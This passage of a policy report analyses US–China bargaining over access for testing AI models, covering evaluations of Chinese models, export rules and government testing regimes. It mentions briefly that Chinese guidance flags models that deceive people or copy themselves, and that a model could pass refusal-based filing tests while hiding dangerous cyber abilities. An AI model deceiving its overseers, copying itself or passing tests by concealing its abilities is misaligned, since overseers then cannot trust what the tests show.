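The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in the late 1980s that states often mind when a partner gains more from a deal than they do, because that partner may be a stronger enemy later. Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where U is the value of a deal to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds its partner gaining more. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own gain.

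Equal black-box access is then worth 1 − k(2 − 1), or 1 − k, to the leading state, which refuses if k is greater than 1. The unequal swap, black-box for grey-box, gives the leading state the larger gain. That swap is worth 1 − 2k to the trailing state, which refuses if k is greater than one half.

A side payment can solve this problem. If the trailing state pays 3.5 for equal grey-box access, each side gains 2.5, whatever the value of k. With k = 1 for both states, the range of acceptable payments narrows from 1–6 to about 2.7–4.3. Concern about relative gains therefore makes a deal harder to find but does not rule one out, as long as the states can divide the gains finely enough.

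The political scientist Duncan Snidal pointed out that concern about relative gains is strongest between two states. If each cares only about the gap between them, one side's gain is always the other's loss, and they have nothing to agree on. The concern matters less as the number of states grows, since a state that refuses every deal falls behind others that cooperate. This is not very reassuring for the United States and China, because they have few other serious competitors in AI.

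Robert Powell instead asked why a state would care about relative gains. In Powell's model, they matter when a rival can turn its gains into an advantage in war. If war is too destructive to be worth fighting, cooperation becomes possible again. Nuclear weapons would make a major war between the United States and China extremely destructive, but either state can launch cyberattacks at much less risk to itself, and capable models make them easier.

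How much each side gains probably matters less to negotiators than what each could do with its gains. If China learned that an American model can't plan an attack on a power grid, it could hardly use this against the United States, but it could use cyber skills distilled from the model. A swap that produced mostly assurance and little leakage might therefore last despite considerable rivalry.

The leading state may also count the same harm twice. Its L already includes the harm from a stronger rival. If it estimates L at 5 because of that harm and then subtracts more because its rival gains 8, it may turn down deals that would benefit it.

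### Whether to negotiate over access at all

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, would keep Chinese access to American models out of the official talks, along with export controls and open-source policy. They accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend their computers, but their objection is largely political. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who called such access "politically radioactive" in the United States. They would have each government share its testing methods without making its own actions conditional on the other's.

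Sharing methods avoids the problem of unequal value because neither side gives up much. MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about the politics of a first round of talks, but their approach offers no obvious way to verify an agreement later.

Writing alone, MacCarthy went further and proposed that authorized auditors test all models for safety, including Chinese open-source ones, before American platforms could host them. Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to accept, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, which lets developers choose among models. This arrangement might persuade the trailing state to open its models further than the leading state does. American developers would have less to gain from a matching Chinese system, because China has not approved any American models for use there.

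Former officials such as Chu make a reasonable case for talking, but it doesn't show that the United States would benefit on balance if both sides opened their models.

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the American advantage is large. A state with a large lead has more to offer, so it can ask for more in return. But the lead would also make equal access harder for that state to accept, because it would have more to lose and would probably learn less from testing a much weaker rival's models.

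The gap now looks smaller than that. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A small difference in scores can hide a larger one on difficult tasks. If the gap closed, equal access might be fairer, because it would be worth about the same to both states. But Anthropic warns that a close race would also push companies to release models faster and make governments reluctant to regulate them, so both sides might be less willing to slow down for tests.

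Chinese critics have objected to unequal terms in technology and trade. Chen and Zhang reported that Tian Feng, the former SenseTime research head, called the distillation accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic, meaning that the leader wants to stop others from advancing the way it did. China's commerce ministry has complained of American "hegemony" and double standards. These complaints are not about inspections, but they suggest how Beijing might receive a proposal that China give grey-box access and get only black-box access.

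In the invented example, the trailing state gains just 1 from that swap, so a loss of prestige worth more than 1 would make it refuse. Equal grey-box access with a payment of 5 would give it the same gain and the leading state 4 instead of 3. Beijing might find this easier to defend at home, especially if the payment were part of a separate trade deal.

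## Open-weight releases as access already given

Several Chinese developers already open their models further than their leading American rivals do, though Beijing might resent a treaty that required China to be more open than the United States. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) publish the weights of their flagship models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed. Anyone can download the Chinese models and test them without asking permission, as CAISI does.

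### What downloaded weights allow

A developer that offers its model only as a service can see what an evaluator asks, limit the number of questions, change the model between tests or cut off access. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. Z.ai therefore couldn't infer the American government's concerns from the questions or adjust the answers to suit the tests.

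An open-weight release gives a rival white-box access on better terms than an inspector would probably get from a treaty. To find out whether an open-weight Chinese model could plan an attack on a power grid, the United States could fine-tune it on secret examples in its own laboratory for as long as it liked. The largest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, but a government can afford that. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once developers publish a model's weights, they can never again withdraw the model or monitor its use.

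The two institutes' published tests don't take full advantage of this. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in safeguards in place. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Either institute could do more, with or without publishing the results.

### What the weights leave out

A model's weights contain no record of how the developer trained it. NVIDIA, which hosts Moonshot's Kimi K3, lists the size of the model's training data and the methods of collecting and labeling it as undisclosed. An American inspector with only the weights would struggle to prove that Moonshot had distilled Claude or used forbidden chips.

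The developer also knows best how to run its model. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. An evaluator without such advice, or without the developer's internal tools, can set a model up poorly and underestimate it as a result.

Finally, the developer decides when to publish. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model between those dates, but could run only a few cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. Released weights also provide no direct information about a stronger model that the developer has not released.

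### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

With the weights, a government can check a foreign developer's claims about its model. CAISI (2026) did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on May 1. DeepSeek's own figures implied that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

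CAISI ran the weights on cloud GPUs with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test, to rule out mistakes in the setup. It then used nine benchmarks in five subjects, chosen before it saw the results. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so in principle DeepSeek could not have trained on their questions. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software in another programming language. The other was a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen.

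| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (not public) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
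| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To combine these scores, CAISI used a one-parameter item response model, a method from the statistics of school exams. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

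CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the actual results, giving the five subjects equal weight. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points of ability roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

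CAISI expressed the capability gap in months by finding which earlier American model had performed about as well. In its wider comparison over time, which covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, the American lead was also usually around eight months.

The method's single ability score hides large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the first three tests in the table. Weighting the subjects differently would give a different lag. The one-parameter model also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, but the mathematics tests had little room to do so because every model in the table scored at least 92%.

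Some of the inputs are also hard to check. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. It has not published PortBench, so developers can't train on it, but China also can't verify the American agency's result. CAISI compared only publicly available models, so DeepSeek may have been further behind the best unreleased American models.

Still, eight months seems better supported than two. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, and its model did worse on several that it left out. UK AISI also found a sizable lag using different tests. On short cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4 performed like a model released five months earlier. In a longer simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model even when it was released.

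### Kimi K3 and the dispute over the gap

Later Chinese models came closer. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6 from February. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* described the commanding American advantage as gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

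The claim that the gap had closed rested mostly on public benchmarks and user preferences. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that K3's benchmark scores probably overstated its ability. He estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six, and added that each month now brings more progress than before. If so, a shorter lag can still mean an equally large difference in ability.

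Official tests also found K3 behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable American models used an average of 20 of these flaws to run code of their choice, the most serious kind of break-in, while K3 never managed to do so. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. But K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, so it could probably break into a small, poorly defended network by itself.

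These results cover only cyber skills and do not estimate the lag in months. The two institutes called them preliminary, and their overall cyber estimate for K3 relied on a single benchmark.

| Chinese model | Estimate by | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, as interpreted by CAISI | General | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
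| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3 | Mowshowitz | General | At least 4, probably 6 |

The gap has probably narrowed since 2025, when UK AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months in cyber skills, but it has not closed. In December 2026, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

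### American open weights

American companies also publish weights, so China has some free access. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the same month as its closed GPT-5. In a later CAISI comparison, gpt-oss solved 43% of the tasks in a software test and GPT-5 solved 63%. In one cyber test, gpt-oss scored 50% and GPT-5 scored 74%.

Chinese researchers can examine gpt-oss as thoroughly as CAISI can examine GLM-5.2, but they learn less about what the best US models can do than CAISI learns about the best Chinese ones. In this case the trailing state gives away more, at least as far as testing is concerned.

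### What is left to trade

In the invented example from the previous section, a leading state that already has its rival's weights gains nothing from a swap that covers only released models, so its I is zero at every level. The trailing state's L is also zero, because it has already given everything away. The leading state's models are still closed, so its losses are the same as before.

| Leading state gives | Leading state's net gain | Trailing state's net gain |
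|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0 − 1 = −1 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| Grey-box | 0 − 5 = −5 | 8 − 0 = +8 |
| White-box | 0 − 12 = −12 | 15 − 0 = +15 |

The leading state would now refuse even equal black-box access, which it accepted when both sides' models were closed. The trailing state could still make the black-box deal worthwhile for both by adding compensation worth between 1 and 3, but the compensation would have to be something other than access to released models.

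If the gap between the two states were narrower, the leading state would lose less by opening its models, but it would still gain nothing.

The real situation is less extreme, because China could still offer things that the released weights do not include, such as training records, technical help with running a model, or tests of models it has not released. If the United States valued black-box access to an unreleased Chinese model at 2, it would again have a net gain of 1 from an equal swap. China would presumably want more in return for this access than for tests of a model that it was about to publish.

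### Influence and goodwill

China may get something else in return for openness. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists several benefits. Chinese models become part of products around the world, and people who build on them may think better of China or buy Chinese cloud services. Openness helps start-ups attract investors and staff. Publishing weights lets others supply the computing power, which helps companies that can't get enough advanced chips to serve all their users. Cheap open models put pressure on American companies' prices.

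These are good reasons for China to publish weights, but they give Washington little reason to offer anything in return. China's benefits come from users and investors, partly at the expense of American companies. If publishing is worthwhile for China anyway, the United States can expect to keep getting the weights without reciprocating.

The influence also varies between models. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own.

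Openness might still help China diplomatically. Its negotiators could argue that the United States owes it some access in return for what Chinese developers have already published. Other countries might find this persuasive, especially if they use the models. The United States would have little to lose by rejecting the argument unless it thought the releases might stop.

### The option to stop publishing

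China cannot withdraw the weights that others have downloaded, but it can keep the next model closed. This gives it something to bargain with.

Suppose the leading state offers black-box access to its own models in exchange for the trailing state's promise to publish its next model's weights. Let q be the chance that the trailing state would keep that model closed without a deal. The leading state always loses 1 by granting access, and with probability q it gains white-box access it would otherwise have missed, worth 5 in the invented example. Its expected gain is 5q − 1, which is positive if q is more than 20%. The trailing state gains 3 from the access it receives and gives up 3 with probability q, so its expected gain is 3 − 3q.

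If q is 50%, each side gains 1.5. If q is zero, the leading state refuses, as before. The trailing state therefore wants the leading state to believe that publication may stop, even if it does not intend to stop.

Such a threat has two weaknesses. Carrying it out would deprive China of the benefits Webster describes, and some Americans would welcome it. UK AISI warns that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a lasting risk of misuse. It also values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to prepare. US officials who share this concern might regard the end of Chinese open releases as a concession rather than a punishment, although American companies that use the models would disagree.

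### China's draft export rules

Webster argued in August 2026 that Beijing had the power to stop open releases but had not decided how to balance openness against security. On October 16, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026).

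The draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek V4 has a little over half as many, so its size alone would not bring it under the restriction.

The rules would apply differently depending on what a company does with its model. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, by the Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (2026), sets out the commerce ministry's explanation.

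| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Has already published the technology | Outside the controls |
| Publishes a restricted model's weights in future | Automatic license, with export possible almost as soon as the company files |
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an online service or app | Outside the controls |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Inside the controls, but an automatic license may be available |
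| Installs a restricted model elsewhere abroad | Inside the controls |

The ministry said the revision was routine and did not target any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) linked it to China's competition with Washington. Both accounts could be partly right. The ministry also promised easier terms for some exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so China could use access to its technology to reward partners.

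One part of the policy took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must name the recipient and describe the technology, its purpose and its expected price. ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) adds that each company must judge for itself whether the rules cover its exports.

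Registration doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account had an interest in calming foreign users, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the same day that another set of Chinese weights was available to download while the proposal was pending.

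The ministries accepted comments until November 15, and it is unclear whether they have since adopted a final list. Even the draft makes the threat to stop publishing more believable, because a government that issues licenses automatically can start refusing them for individual models without creating a new procedure. An opinion article in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), similarly concluded that Beijing was showing it could stop open releases without actually stopping them.

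The draft could also affect inspections. American testers who questioned a Chinese model through an online service would apparently fall outside the controls. To let them run an unpublished model of more than 2 trillion parameters on American government computers, its developer would probably need an export license. The rules for cyber tools might be stricter, because the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. If the ministries applied that ban to general models that are good at hacking, Chinese developers could not legally hand over the models that American inspectors would most want to examine.

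## What governments can see of their own developers' models

The United States or China would need a developer's cooperation before it could let the other's inspectors query that developer's closed models. The access a government already has to its own developers' models is therefore a useful guide to what it could promise a rival. That access varies in how deeply the government can examine a model and in whether it can require developers to allow the examination.

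A government can hardly promise to let foreign inspectors fine-tune a model if its own testers can only query it. A developer has more reason to trust its own government than a foreign one, because its own government can prosecute an official who leaks a trade secret and usually wants its companies to succeed. The developer would also expect its own government to ask for any access the rival had been given.

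A state can promise more access than this baseline. Chinese developers that publish their weights already give everyone white-box access. For closed models, a promise well beyond the baseline would need a new law or an unusually willing company.

### CAISI's agreements

By May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with five American developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the new agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

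Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is still black-box access, and NIST's announcement does not mention weights, activations or fine-tuning. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which probably require running a copy of the model on a secure computer outside the developer's ordinary service. But testers can use a copy without being able to inspect its internals, so classified testing doesn't show that CAISI has white-box access.

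Staff from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations. The Department of Energy also has its own arrangement with Anthropic. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the department's nuclear security agency and laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024 to find out whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

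CAISI has skilled testers but little power. It can't license a model or delay a release, and its agreements are voluntary. It has also had an unstable year. The White House forced out one director in April after four days, Asia Society reports, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director would run the center temporarily. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations, though it has since published findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

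By late October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) noted. That benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and the company Scale AI built the test with the center's help. Scale found that models usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dangerous.

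### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that gave the security agencies a larger role. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set a 60-day deadline for several departments to complete two tasks.

They had to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

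- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners"
- help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen their defenses

The review period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* notes that an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so a full review period would barely meet the 20-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues set for even their lowest access level.

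The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It requires protections for developers, including confidentiality, limits on how the government uses its access, and safeguards against insider theft. If developers need such terms before they open a model to their own government, they would presumably want much stricter ones before opening it to a rival government.

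The White House completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended a White House meeting on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies would review each model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

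That last preference would limit what the government could show a rival. Developers may use a model internally for months before it is ready to release, and a state worried about an opponent's best systems would want information about that period.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* adds that the government and the company agree on security terms for each review. But neither the order nor the published accounts of the framework specify whether reviewers can see a model's activations, fine-tune it or hold its weights. A month after the meeting, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting found that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. Officials had not let them photograph the document, so they were working largely from memory. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework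 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since publishing a cyber benchmark might help attackers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), accepted that argument for the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works." Semafor also reported concerns that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a process they knew little about.

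The secrecy is a more basic problem for foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that even American allies would have to guess how the process worked, and that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. If Washington offered Beijing "the same access we have ourselves", Beijing would have no way to verify this.

### Pressure behind the voluntary rules

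An American developer can legally decline to join the framework, but declining may be risky. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two cases from June. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a few trusted partners, and officials approved individual users. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

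This is a strange power for a negotiator to rely on. Both cases show that the government can stop or limit a release, but not that it can make a company open a model to testers. A company that fears a ban has a good reason to give testers access anyway, but a threat to block a release works only on models that the developer wants to sell.

A government's access to its own developers' models can shrink as well as grow. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order requiring some developers to share safety test results with the government. A rival might reasonably doubt that an access agreement based on executive orders would survive the next election. Congress could make access more durable, and there is a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, but as of August lawmakers had not passed a federal testing requirement.

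Offering too much in an access agreement could also leave the US government knowing less about American models than before. CAISI's access depends on trust, and developers might give it less access if they thought that Chinese inspectors would get the same access.

### How China's filing system works

China has had binding rules for public AI services since August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. According to Asia Society, such services get clearance mainly through the filing system of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

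The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that develops a model without offering it publicly there is exempt. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes general chatbots.

The developer begins by testing its own service or hiring someone to do it. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024 sets out what to measure, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses. It sets numerical targets, such as these:

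| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, read by people | 1,000 answers | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The developer then applies to the CAC's local office. The application includes the assessment report, the terms of service, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Officials can learn a good deal from it about how the company filters its data and the model's answers.

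Next, officials question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local CAC staff were testing models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot with large sets of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. The staff also reviewed training data and safety procedures. If the local office is satisfied, the application goes to the central CAC, which publishes lists of approved services.

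The regulator can still inspect a company after launch. Under Article 19 of the measures, the company must then explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labeling rules and how its algorithms work, and provide "necessary" technical and data support. Officials must protect any trade secrets they learn this way. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can suspend its service.

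None of these published requirements makes developers hand over weights or give officials access to activations. A regulator could try to interpret "necessary" technical support to include both, and Chinese security agencies have broad powers under other laws, so the state could probably get deeper access if it badly wanted it. Officials can also download the weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai after release. But routine filing gives the CAC only black-box access to the model, along with a lot of information about its data and filters.

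That combination is more useful for censorship than for arms inspection. The filing tests reward refusal, so a model that knew exactly how to attack a power grid could pass them by declining to explain. The developer also supplies the refusal questions, so it knows what to prepare for. CAISI's tests without safeguards come much closer to showing what a rival would want to know, which is what the model can do.

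### China and frontier risks

Chinese authorities do recognize more dangerous abilities. The 2024 technical document told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it set no tests for these abilities. In September 2025, TC260 and the national cyber emergency center issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and introduces a system for grading risks. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. The framework is guidance, and developers do not have to meet it to launch a model.

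An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but doesn't specify a test or assign the work to an agency. The export rules that China proposed in October would add some information about large models going abroad, but officials can't tell from a model's size and foreign buyer whether it can carry out a cyberattack.

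Several Chinese institutions could test for such abilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an organization that works on AI safety in China, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. China's nominal counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that includes the laboratory. Some members evaluate models, but the network itself does not. Asia Society saw no sign that these institutions worked with Chinese developers as closely as CAISI works with American ones, or that they tested models in classified conditions. It judged that, as of mid-2026, China still had no agency with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks.

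### The two baselines compared

| Arrangement | Level of access | Timing | Legal force | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI's agreements | Black-box, often with safeguards reduced or removed; anything deeper not public | Before and after release | Voluntary | Security risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical |
| US: June order and August framework | Not public | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary, under some pressure | Cyber abilities |
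| US: nuclear tests of Anthropic's models | Not public | Since April 2024 | Partnership | Nuclear and radiological risks |
| China: filing and assessment | Black-box, with documents on training data and filters | Before public launch, with later inspections | Mandatory for public services | Mostly content |

China has the stronger legal power, but its routine tests are less relevant to a rival. The United States has better tests, but it relies on companies to take them voluntarily. Beijing could probably improve its testing faster because it could add new tests to its existing compulsory procedure. Washington would need an act of Congress, or a much bolder use of existing powers, to make testing compulsory.

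In several of the deals in the invented example earlier in this report, one state gave grey-box or white-box access. Nothing published shows that either government routinely gets such access to closed models from its own developers. Of those deals, both governments could now offer only equal black-box access without asking their developers for a new kind of access. Even then, China would have to persuade or compel a developer to remove its safeguards.

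### Skill and authority in different hands

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about testing models often have no say in decisions about them, and the agencies that decide often lack the skill to test. In the United States, CAISI has the closest ties to developers, the NSA has the threshold, and Treasury leads the talks with China. In China, the CAC can keep a service off the market, the technical institutes know more about frontier risks, and trade officials lead the talks. Asia Society doubts that China's commerce or foreign ministries could get its military, security and industrial agencies to comply.

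The Trump administration has since tried to improve coordination by bringing several of the relevant officials together in a Super Intelligence Force. In early October it appointed the force's leaders, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as chair and Bessent among the reported members (Yildirim 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). But the force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and having the head of American intelligence in charge will not reassure Chinese officials who already suspect that inspections are a cover for spying.

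A swap signed by the current negotiators could therefore fail even if both meant to keep it. Bessent could promise access to an unreleased American model, and the developer could refuse. Vice-Premier He Lifeng could promise access to an unreleased Chinese model, and the security ministry could object that it was too sensitive. Each side might then accuse the other of cheating, when the negotiator had promised something outside his control. Before signing, each government would do well to ask which agency would deliver the access and request some evidence that it had already obtained such access at home.

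Suitable inspectors are also hard to find. CAISI is the obvious American choice, but Asia Society thinks CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models make it an awkward diplomatic partner. The NSA would be worse, since it conducts cyber operations against China. On the Chinese side, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has relevant experience but has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025.

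The two governments could instead test their own models and exchange the results, which would require no foreign access. But the American cyber benchmark is classified, so Washington could probably not explain in detail what a model had to do to pass. China's filing results would be easier to describe but mostly irrelevant. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with, because neither country wants third parties to acquire such weapons. But the American tests of models for nuclear risks take place in a Top Secret environment, so the two sides would first need a test they could show each other.

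## Private developers who can refuse foreign access

A government that promises a rival access to a closed model depends on the developer to provide it, because the developer keeps the weights, runs the servers and employs the people who know how to set the model up. If the developer refuses, the government has to persuade, pay or force it to comply.

### Veto players and two-level games

The political scientist George Tsebelis calls an actor a veto player if a change in policy requires that actor's consent. In *Veto Players* (2002), he considers the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the current one. Adding a veto player can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

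Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many days a year Chinese testers may query an American model. In this invented example, China wants as many days as possible and thinks fewer than 10 would be pointless, while the United States would accept up to 30. They could agree on any number from 10 to 30. If the developer must also agree and would accept at most 15, the range shrinks to 10 to 15. If the developer would accept at most 5, no deal is possible.

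A second developer with a limit of 20 would change nothing, because it would accept anything the first one accepts. The most reluctant company's limit therefore matters more than the number of companies.

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes the same problem from the negotiator's side. A negotiator plays a "two-level game", bargaining with both a foreign counterpart and the people at home who must approve the deal. Putnam calls the deals those people would approve the negotiator's "win-set". The two sides can agree only if their win-sets overlap, but a small win-set can help the negotiator who has it. If everyone knows that Washington would accept 30 days, China can hold out for 30, but if the developer refuses to go above 15, the American negotiator can truthfully say that China will get no more than that.

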